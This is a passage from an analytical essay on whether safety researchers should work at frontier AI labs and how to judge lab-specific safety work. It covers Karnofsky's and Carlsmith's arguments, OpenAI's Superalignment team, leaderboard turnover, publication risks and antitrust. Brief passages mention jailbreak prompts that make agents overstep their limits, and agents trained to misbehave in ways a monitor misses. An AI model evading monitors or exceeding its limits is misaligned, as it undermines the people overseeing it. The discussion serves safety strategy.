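Karnofsky had answered an important part of this a year earlier, in his 80,000 Hours interview. He accepts that universalizing is the right way to think about something like littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do behaved as you do. He denies that the AI race is like that. In his view, too many of the competitors have no wish to slow down, whereas the usual picture, he says, is that every company wants to and speeds up only because the others won't. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. He suspects that a few would accept a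 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.

If Anthropic withdrew, such competitors would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Karnofsky sees little or no correlation between his decision to leave the race and theirs, so the question of what would happen if everyone left doesn't apply to his situation. He compares himself to a person surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, who doesn't betray any cooperative arrangement by fighting back.

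He then considers what would happen if everybody who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and wants the world to move much more slowly stayed away from AI companies altogether. He expects that progress would slow slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. All else being equal, he would like the slowdown, but he thinks the overall result would be bad.

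This second argument also involves choosing on behalf of many people. Karnofsky imagines everyone who shares his outlook making the same choice, and he still concludes that they should take part. In the comments on Ngo's post, one commenter pictured a world in which everyone worried about AI had avoided the frontier labs, and thought it looked worse, partly because no lab leaders would have spoken publicly about the danger. Another pointed out that the first commenter had applied Ngo's own principle and reached the opposite conclusion. Choosing for a larger group still requires predicting what would happen if that group acted, so Ngo's principle depends on a kind of prediction he distrusts.

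Of the six reasons, Karnofsky's argument deals most directly with logical correlation. It is convincing about competitors who want to race, but much less so about people who think as he does. Ngo's history suggests that alignment-minded researchers at several labs made similar decisions for similar reasons, and that together they had a large effect. One commenter thinks Ngo overestimates how correlated people's decisions are, but accepts that the AI safety community may have brought AI forward by as much as two to four years. Karnofsky may still be right about the present, now that many more companies and investors are involved.

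A rival chief executive's wish to race barely weakens the points about norms and copying, because they depend on ordinary influence over colleagues, students and job applicants. Karnofsky probably has considerable influence of this kind, as he co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

His argument also doesn't rebut the two reasons for thinking that one's influence may be larger than it appears. But those reasons don't favor either joining a lab or staying out, because more influence makes the effect of joining larger, whether that effect is good or bad.

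People who have the Kantian intuition can keep it too. Kant asked what a person could will for everyone, so expecting others to behave badly doesn't release anyone from the duty. But whether a policy passes Kant's test depends on how one words it. "Race to build a dangerous technology before anyone else does" looks terrible as a universal law, while "If others are certain to build it, help to build it more carefully" looks far better.

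The rival test makes no claim about what competitors will do, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. It can also be applied to Karnofsky's argument. A researcher at any frontier lab could say that most competitors don't want to slow down. To conclude that their own lab should stay in the race, they must also believe that it will do more good in the lead than the others would, and that belief depends on facts about the lab.

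An exchange between Ngo and Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, shows where the test is most useful. Ngo compared the AI race to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country could find sensible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks replied that the comparison mostly applies to people trying to help a preferred side win. He suggested that a well-meaning person in a war might instead be a medic, or an engineer who improves weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that it will also make their army more effective. He thought the engineer's role was closer to the current situation in AI.

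An AI agent that stays within its instructions is more like an accurate targeting system than like better medical care, because it does less accidental damage but also strengthens whoever owns it. A medic could welcome better treatment in the enemy's field hospitals, but a weapons engineer would have to think hard before wishing the enemy more accurate targeting.

### Which differences between labs count

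A fact about a lab justifies judging its project differently from a rival's if the fact meets three conditions. It must affect how much good or harm the project does. Someone at a rival lab must be able to check it. And if it became true of the rival, the rival's version of the project would have to get the same verdict. The third condition closes the gap in Hare's rule. For example, a researcher may say they trust their lab because its founders left another company over safety. No rival can acquire that history, so the researcher should say what the founders now do differently, which a rival could copy.

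Documented safeguards can meet all three conditions. If one lab lets outside testers examine its agent before release and publishes what they find, while another does neither, a researcher has good reason to be more comfortable with the first lab selling an agent for unsupervised work. Access to a particular model can also meet the conditions. If only one lab has a model that shows some worrying behaviour, that lab is the best place to study the behaviour, and its rivals can confirm that they have no such model. If a rival later builds one, researchers should be just as willing to support the same project there.

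Trust in colleagues fails the second condition. Marks, for example, writes that Anthropic's leaders have been "generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments" when safety staff ask for things, but he adds that if they have fooled him, they would probably fool his readers too. He has seen far more of them than any outsider has, and he may be right. But a researcher at another company can say the same about the leaders there, and neither researcher can show the other that the trust is justified.

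Ngo (2024) wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* while working at OpenAI. It describes how people who want power for good reasons often do the same things as people who simply want power, such as raising money, gaining influence and withholding research. Observers therefore tend to ignore stated motives and look at how an action changes the balance of power. Ngo thought this habit was useful because people often invent arguments for their actions afterwards.

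A company's record falls somewhere in between, because outsiders can check parts of it. In his 2026 post, Ngo originally accused Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, of being unwilling to delay an influential paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power. Commenters replied that the authors had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo is one of Amodei's harsher critics, but this specific evidence persuaded him to withdraw the accusation.

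People can't hold a lab to intentions its leaders keep private. Ngo says that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic wouldn't advance AI capabilities, its employees and other alignment researchers could have responded properly when the company began to push the frontier.

A belief that fails these conditions may still be true. The researcher can keep it, but they should record it as an assumption and judge the project again without it. The agent project would still reduce accidents, but the claim that the lab's extra sales make the world safer would lose its support. Sometimes the lab can make the assumption one that others can check. For example, if its leaders would withdraw a misbehaving agent, they can publish the accident rate at which they would do so.

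## Would it still matter if one's own lab lost the race?

A lab can have every safeguard on a researcher's list and still not build the systems that matter most. In the lost-race test, the researcher assumes that their lab won't build them. Under that assumption, the published training method in the worked example kept most of its value, while the in-house reliability work kept almost none. Labs can lose in several ways, and how much value a project keeps depends on which one happens.

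### Five ways to lose

In the most obvious case of losing, a rival builds the decisive systems first. The overtaken lab keeps its staff, code and customers, and its safety methods still protect those customers. The methods don't make the rival's systems safer unless the rival has them too. The lab may be more willing to publish them once it has no lead to protect, but by then the rival may have finished training.

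A lab may also stop training larger models, either because a regulator bars it from doing so or because its own leaders decide to stop. It keeps its results and has little commercial reason to hide them. But its newest model soon falls behind its rivals' models, so its research that depends on studying the most capable systems stalls.

If another company buys the lab, the buyer owns all its unpublished work and can continue it, shelve it or merge the team into another one. Staff who leave can't take the code with them.

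A government might take over one or more labs and run them as a secret project. A lab's in-house safety methods could then become more important, if the project adopts that lab's training pipeline (the sequence of steps and software that produces a model). Outside researchers would be worse off, because labs today at least hint at their methods in the reports they release with new models, and a secret project would have little reason to do so.

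Finally, a lab's leaders may change, or change their minds, and end the safety team. The lab may still win the race. In the earlier formula, its chance of building the decisive systems, p, stays the same, but the chance that those systems go well, s, falls. A researcher who thinks of losing only as a rival pulling ahead will overlook this possibility.

### How to run the test

The researcher first lists what the project will produce, as things that somebody could hold: papers, code, data, trained people, standards, evidence given to governments. For each way of losing, they then write down who would hold each item the next day and whether that person could use it without the lab's own models. For the agent project from the opening example, the answers might look like this:

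| Output | A rival overtakes the lab | The lab has to stop | Another company buys it | A government takes it over | Leaders end the safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper and trial tasks | Anyone can use them | Anyone can use them | Anyone can use them | Anyone can use them | Anyone can use them |
| Code tied to the lab's pipeline | Protects the lab's own users | Sits idle | Buyer decides | Useful if the project keeps the pipeline | Runs until someone removes it |
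| Unpublished results | Lab can release them, perhaps too late | Lab can release them | Buyer decides | Probably secret | Probably stay in company files |
| Engineers who know the method | Stay or move | Many move | Many move | Some join the project | Many move |
| Evidence already given to a regulator | Regulator keeps it | Regulator keeps it | Regulator keeps it | Regulator keeps it | Regulator keeps it |
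| Influence over the chief executive | Worth much less | Worth much less | Gone if the buyer replaces them | Depends on who runs the project | Mostly gone |

The answers should describe the project as it will stand at the end of next month. A paper that the team still intends to write counts as an unpublished result, because a lab that is losing a race, or a team that is about to close, may not have time to write up what it knows.

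The researcher can also try to name one person outside the lab who could continue the work using only the items that remain. If no one comes to mind, the surviving papers and code may be less useful than they look.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

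Those figures make the lead look more fragile than it was, because they include times when a lab's new model overtook its own previous one. A later Epoch AI table, which also gives 17 changes by June 2026, lists the company behind each model. In nine of the changes, one company overtook another, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced its own model. From 29 February 2024, when Anthropic first took the lead, to 9 June 2026, when it took it for the third time, OpenAI led for about 80% of the days, Anthropic for 15% and Google DeepMind for 5%. Still, the leading company would have changed about four times, on average, during a year-long project.

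Epoch's count stops in June, and competition at the top has been closer since then. In September, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's new model scored 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with Astra at 169, after the index had revised Astra's score upwards. When Hong (2026) tested newer models from the same two companies in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, those models were at the top. A researcher relying on OpenAI's record up to June would have been too confident about its lead in the autumn.

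A Chinese lab taking the lead would be a bigger change. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

### Why leading an index isn't winning

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new benchmarks arrive. Whether Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 depends on the version of the index. It is 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the first version and 0.8 points ahead in the later one.

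Other rankings also disagree about who is in front. In November 2026, three of them had three different leaders:

- Claude Fable 5.2 moved to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that it led only at its most expensive setting and was otherwise in a tie at 62.
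- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of commercially valuable tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, had introduced that month.
- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena ranking, in which people vote between anonymous answers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

Some abilities also matter more to the race than others. Lee reports that when GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead in September, it still trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, with a score of 164 to Fable's 167. If the race depends on which lab's AI is best at building the next AI, the software engineering score may have been more important than the overall one. A lab may also have a stronger unreleased system, which no public ranking will include.

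The largest difference is that a lab can lose an index lead in a few weeks, whereas winning means building the decisive systems. The leading models of late 2026 don't look like those systems yet. Hong gave the top two real work from Epoch's offices, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

So the record isn't enough to calculate a lab's chance of winning. But three companies have been close enough to trade places, and a researcher at any of them who puts their own lab's chance near 100% is ignoring recent history. There have been too few takeovers, bans and safety team closures to calculate a rate for those either.

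### What was left of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In one well-documented loss that involved no rival, OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* names the team's leaders as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

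The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI confirmed days later that it had disbanded the team. Quartz reported that OpenAI told Wired other research efforts would absorb the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said this change had begun weeks earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled its promise of computing power for the team.

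OpenAI was ahead in the race at the time. Its GPT-4o had taken first place on Epoch's index that same week, and the company held first place for most of the next two years. A team member who had asked in 2023 what their work would be worth if Google won would have prepared for a different loss from the one that happened.

Much of what the team had published remained useful. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), dealt with the problem that people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Since no such AI existed, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels from this model, which was at about the level of GPT-2 and made mistakes. GPT-4 did better than the small model. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where the small model disagreed,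 it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task labs particularly care about.

OpenAI released code with the paper and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, so other people could continue the work without OpenAI's models or permission. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reproduced the effect on openly available models. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for one class of prediction problems, the student's improvement over its teacher is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher's labels.

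A second paper produced a method that other researchers could reuse, but its most impressive product is tied to one company's model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, June 2024) came out after the team had gone, with Sutskever and Leike among its authors. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. The researchers trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. They published the method, along with code and autoencoders for open models, and EleutherAI has since built a software library that roughly follows their recipe. But nobody outside OpenAI can use an autoencoder for GPT-4 without access to GPT-4's internals.

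The researchers also moved to other labs. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. In August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more safety-minded researchers who had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who all went to Anthropic. Under the lost-race test, these moves preserved value because the researchers could keep using what they had learned, even though someone who wanted OpenAI in particular to win would see them as helping a competitor.

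OpenAI lost things that were harder to move. The team was meant to have a large, guaranteed share of the leading lab's computing power, two leaders with the standing to defend that share, and four years to solve its problem. When Leike left, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company soon formed a Safety and Security Committee led by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Fortune (2024) described as having the same responsibility as the team. But the committee's job was to make recommendations about OpenAI's projects, so it couldn't replace a research group. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much unpublished work the team left behind.

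A researcher applying the test in 2023 could have predicted most of this. The computing power and the leaders' influence depended completely on OpenAI's goodwill, while the papers, code and grants no longer did once they had been published or awarded.

### When work for one lab is still worth doing

People who do in-house safety work can reasonably reply that somebody has to make the leading lab's systems safe, and that if their own lab has a good chance of leading, work that only it can use may be the best work available. They can also test that work on the real model, fix what breaks and make sure the company applies it, none of which they can do at a rival.

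The less likely a researcher's lab is to build the decisive systems, the more effective in-house work must be to beat work that every developer would use. If the lab's chance is p, the in-house work is worth more only if it improves the lab's own safety by more than 1/p times as much as the shared work improves each developer's. That threshold is 1.25 times at p = 0.8, 2.5 times at p = 0.4, and nearly seven times at p = 0.15.

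Between early 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI's share of time at the top of Epoch's index was 0.8 and Anthropic's was 0.15. These shares aren't chances of winning, for the reasons above, but treating them as if they were shows how much the reply's result can differ between two frontier labs. The top place is now close to a tie, so a chance of about 0.4 seems more reasonable for either company. That sets a bar of 2.5 (1/0.4), which in-house work can clear, especially if other developers would be slow to adopt the alternative.

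The Superalignment case adds a condition that the reply usually leaves out, which is that the lab must still be using the work when it gets in front. If a researcher gives their lab a 40% chance of building the decisive systems and a 50% chance of having kept the safety measure until then, the combined chance is 20%, and the in-house work has to be five times as effective. A measure built into the standard training pipeline, where removing it would take effort, should get a higher figure than 50%. One that depends on a single team arguing for it before each release should probably get a lower one.

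If every lab's systems have to be safe, as in some of the race models described earlier, the reply doesn't depend on which lab is ahead, because making one's own lab safer is valuable wherever it ranks.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025, Carlsmith set out the case for joining Anthropic, along with many doubts. He was going to help write what the company calls a constitution, a document describing how its model Claude should think and behave. He was not sure that joining was the right decision, but thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out.

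He thinks the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may do it anyway. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, and he likes the AI industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic.

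Most of the good he expects doesn't require Anthropic to build the decisive systems. He mentions setting an example of how to evaluate dangerous models, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. He also expects to learn a great deal even if he doesn't stay, and he could use that experience elsewhere. But if Anthropic fell far behind, it would have less evidence to share and less influence over industry practice.

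Carlsmith's own job is a harder case, because a constitution for Claude directly affects only Claude. He concedes that even if Anthropic wins, most of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey such a document, however well it is written. He gives several reasons for doing the work anyway, including that a model could cause a disaster while following badly chosen instructions and that he is unusually well suited to the work. Whether it would still matter if Anthropic lost the race depends largely on whether other labs can use the text. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so the document now belongs in the top row of the table above, but the company's methods for training Claude to follow it do not.

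Carlsmith also raises the lost-race problem for the whole field. He worries that so many safety researchers now work at Anthropic that there is "general over-exposure to a particular point of failure". If the company were sold or taken over, or if its leaders lost interest in safety, a large part of the field would be affected at once. He thinks this is a good reason for others to consider non-profits, governments and other AI companies. He accepts that he is adding to the concentration himself, because he thinks his job at Anthropic suits him better than a similar one elsewhere would.

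He might even welcome one way of losing. He writes that there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it makes public. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure to continue. One commenter wondered whether investors would then replace Dario Amodei, the chief executive. As the commenter understood it, a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, so investors couldn't remove him directly. But the commenter thought a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first.

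A researcher at Anthropic can prepare for the company losing the race without knowing whether it will. If the company stopped training new models next month, it could readily hand over the methods it had already written up clearly enough for outsiders to follow. Handing over the rest would depend on how many of the people who understood them were still there.

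## Could it be published to every developer?

A lab could release its methods while it is still competing, not only after it has lost the race. In the publication test, the researcher asks whether the lab could give the full method to every developer now and, if not, writes down why.

### How to run the test

The full method means everything a competent engineer at another lab would need to get the same result. A paper that reports a fall in overstepping from 5% to 1% but describes the training in two paragraphs doesn't include the full method.

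Few projects are equally safe to release in every part, so the researcher first breaks the project into pieces. Beside each piece they write the main reason for holding it back, the widest group that could have it anyway, and the event that would end the need for secrecy. Nearly every reason is of one of these kinds:

- Misuse: the piece would help somebody who wants to do harm.
- Capabilities: it would help everyone to build more powerful AI sooner.
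- Safeguard: it describes a protection that works less well once people know about it.
- Advantage: releasing it would cost the lab customers, money or a lead.

Only the last kind of reason shows that the work's value is competitive. Someone with no stake in the lab could accept any of the others. Sometimes the only obstacle is the weeks it would take to write up the method. In that case, the lab could publish but has decided that it gains more by spending those weeks on other work, and this reason usually belongs under competitive advantage too.

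For the agent project, the answers might look like this:

| Piece | Reason to hold it back | Widest safe audience | Secrecy ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Rivals' agents would catch up (advantage) | Everyone | No need to wait |
| The 1,000 trial tasks | Developers could train on them, making good scores meaningless (safeguard) | Half for everyone, half for outside testers | New tasks replace them |
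| Prompts that still make the agent overstep | Attackers could use them (misuse) | Other frontier developers | Developers have fixed the flaw |
| A shortcut that halves the cost of training any agent | Faster progress everywhere (capabilities) | The safety team | Hard to say |

Here, the lab is withholding the training method, the most important piece, for commercial reasons. But its staff could truthfully tell an outsider that the project contains dangerous material, because the prompts are dangerous. If the researcher had given one answer for the whole project, the danger of the prompts would have seemed to justify withholding the training method too.

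### How a good reason can hide a commercial one

Each of the respectable reasons implies something about how the lab should behave, and a researcher can check whether it does.

A lab that worries about misuse by criminals and hostile states should still be fairly comfortable sharing the method confidentially with other frontier developers, who already have more dangerous things on their servers. If it refuses, it has another reason as well, perhaps doubts about its rivals' security or a wish to stay ahead of them.

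A lab that worries the method would speed up AI should hesitate to use it too. If it builds the training shortcut into its next product, it is objecting only to faster progress by others. The lab may be right that one lab going faster is less dangerous than five, but that is an argument for favouring one developer, and the researcher should record it as one.

The need to protect safeguards usually justifies withholding less than people claim. Attackers who knew exactly which phrases set off a filter could avoid them, but they would gain much less from learning how engineers built it. The lab can often publish the filter's design and keep its settings secret.

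A lab can also have mixed reasons for keeping a method secret. One way to separate the commercial reasons from the others is to ask whether the lab would still keep it secret if the method had no commercial value.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, came close to being that imaginary lab. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless somebody made a specific case for releasing them. He worried that a better understanding of how to align AI might also make AI easier to build, and that researchers would think less freely if they had to keep deciding which ideas were safe to share. MIRI had no product and no customers, so its worry about making AI easier to build was probably sincere, as it seems to have been for Kulveit's group. But the policy meant that outsiders saw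 too little of the work to point out mistakes along the way, and in late 2020 MIRI said that this research had largely fallen short of its hopes and that it would change direction.

Google DeepMind's reported restrictions look different. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the lab had tightened its review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. One current researcher couldn't imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper today. That 2017 Google paper introduced the design that underlies nearly all current language models. A person close to the lab told the newspaper that the lab doesn't block papers on security flaws and gives affected companies time to fix them.

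An embargo on "strategic" papers is hard to explain except as a way to protect a competitive advantage, but that motive doesn't make it harmful. A paper that would mainly help rivals build stronger models may be better left unpublished. The embargo becomes a problem if it also covers safety methods, because other developers then go without them for six months for no reason an outsider would accept.

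### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

The risk of misuse is sometimes a good reason not to publish, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a way to check. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Many critics of that decision drew on the practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw normally warn the software's maker and then publish.

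Publishing software flaws works well because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Many misuses of AI have no patch. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which a software update can't change.

Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it another way. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the idea but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, a defence exists, and they can spread it easily. The balance also depends on which part of a project is published. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves.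 Code helps weaker groups, and a finished model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

For the agent project, this separates the list of prompts that defeat the agent's limits from the training method. Anyone can use the prompts, but applying the method takes engineers, computing power and a capable model. The groups in the Goldilocks zone are therefore mostly other AI developers, whom the researcher hopes to reach. If the method is inexpensive and works on models that anyone can download, the zone gets wider and could include fraudsters, who would also like an agent that does exactly what its operator says.

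Publishing a defense can also help attackers evade it. Researchers built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and a detector for those articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. A lab that publishes a monitor for misbehaving agents runs a similar risk, because another developer could train an agent, even by accident, to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

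Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They set aside other benefits of openness, such as faster science and public scrutiny of labs, so their result alone doesn't settle whether to publish. They also reject the argument that publishing is justified because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Ngo gives similar advice about choosing for many people. Both pieces of advice are awkward for a lab that keeps its alignment methods secret, because it would have to want every other lab to do the same.

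### When other developers spend the safety on speed

Publishing the paper could backfire even if no attacker reads it, because other developers might respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, as drivers might go faster with better brakes. Economists call this risk compensation.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models a technology race between two rival states. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. Waiting has a benefit because knowledge grows by chance over time, and a state that fully masters the technology can no longer cause a disaster.

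If researchers made the most powerful version somewhat safer and both states carried on as before, the race would be safer too. But a state that was only just holding back may now deploy, which puts pressure on the other to do the same.

The draft includes an example with fairly low enmity, in which one state starts ahead. Solving the model with the settings of that example gives these results:

| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Risk that the race ends in disaster |
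|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if they draw level, both deploy the weaker version | About 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful | About 10% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they have | About 16% |
| 6% | The same | About 6% |

Cutting the technology's own risk from 22% to 15% roughly quadruples the risk of the race. A further cut to 6% reverses most of that increase, because by then the states have no caution left to give up and can no longer offset improvements in safety by being less careful.

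The result depends on several conditions. The most important, stated in the public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is that competitors "are not deploying the riskiest technologies". If they already are, better safety helps. The improvement must also be too small to reach the level beyond which more safety always lowers the total risk. A safety improvement is more likely to reduce the overall risk between bitter enemies, because they cut corners anyway, while milder rivals need a larger one before the benefit outweighs the lost caution. In the model, both states also know how dangerous each version is, and a shared disaster is worse for either of them than losing.

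AI companies may not fit that last pair of assumptions. A comment on *notes on risk compensation*, a forum post about the same logic, suggests that the real issue is disagreement about how large the danger is. A lab that already thinks its agent is safe has little reason to change its plans when the agent becomes safer, so the improvement would keep most of its value. The post's writer replied that the post set out the logic so readers could judge where it applies, and didn't claim that it applies in any particular case.

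A researcher who cites risk compensation as a reason for secrecy should therefore name what other labs are currently refraining from doing. If rivals won't sell agents for day-long unsupervised jobs because the agents overstep too often, publishing the method may bring those products to market. If rivals already sell them, publishing mostly prevents accidents.

The researcher's own lab faces the same temptation. In the rival test, the anonymous developer planned to keep its method secret and sell the agent for longer unsupervised jobs, which is also risk compensation. The risk-compensation argument can therefore be a reason not to use the method at all, or to improve it before anyone does. It supports giving the method to a single lab only if that lab will keep the added safety instead of using it to take more risk, and the lab could publicly commit to that.

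### Routes between secrecy and open release

When a piece really is too dangerous to post on the internet, the lab can still pass it to a smaller group.

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out xAI and every Chinese lab. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), it is voluntary, narrow in scope and restricted to members, and it covers three subjects:

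- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards
- threats to models, such as attempts to steal them or tamper with them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum had already tried something similar, alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Its *Progress Update* (February 2026) says that members have since shared material ranging from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum also planned a trial with frontier companies outside its membership, and wanted to develop tools that the wider field could use but that are too sensitive to release publicly.

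This agreement covers a prompt that makes agents ignore their limits. None of its three categories mentions training methods that prevent this, although members may have stretched "safety protocols" to include them. The Forum is therefore suitable for sharing what a lab withholds from publication because of misuse, but it is doubtful whether it is suitable for sharing alignment methods. Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public, and the claim that it has made models safer comes from the Forum itself. A researcher who says "we share it through the Forum" should be able to name what the lab sent and when, so that somebody at another member company could confirm it.

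Governments are another possible audience. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing officials on a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from attacks on their own models. A specialist body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could also test a secret safeguard without revealing it to competitors. The test would help check whether the safeguard works, but it wouldn't make other developers' models safer unless the lab allowed the institute to pass the method on.

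Two labs can also deal with each other directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's models. Felstead notes as a weakness that the exercise covered only models already on sale.

Finally, a lab can publish after a delay. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and researchers who find a software flaw often wait about a month for a patch before publishing it. A delay makes sense when someone is using the time to fix a problem, but even a short delay for commercial reasons can harm everyone else. Six months is more than three times as long as the typical model spent at the top of Epoch AI's index, so a rival may have trained and released its next model before the paper appears.

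### What competition law allows

Some labs worry that cooperating on safety could break antitrust law, and in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance. The worry has some basis, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade in the United States. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

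Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would pass antitrust review, and that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models together are unlikely to raise serious concerns. The risk comes when companies also exchange release dates or pricing plans, or agree to pause development together, because a court could treat a joint pause as a restriction of output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research under a contract and lets the parties limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict what the parties supply. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to coordinated slowdowns from the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the protection from current statutes as partial.

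Antitrust law gives a lab little excuse for not publishing its method. A Section 1 case needs an agreement, and a lab that posts its method online for everyone hasn't made one. Antitrust law might still explain why a lab won't send its training recipe privately to two favoured competitors while shutting out smaller ones.

American officials took a similar position on private sharing in September 2026, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The article also cautions that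 talks about capabilities, training investment or release timing carry more antitrust risk than talks about flaws and threats, and that private plaintiffs can sue even if the agencies don't object.

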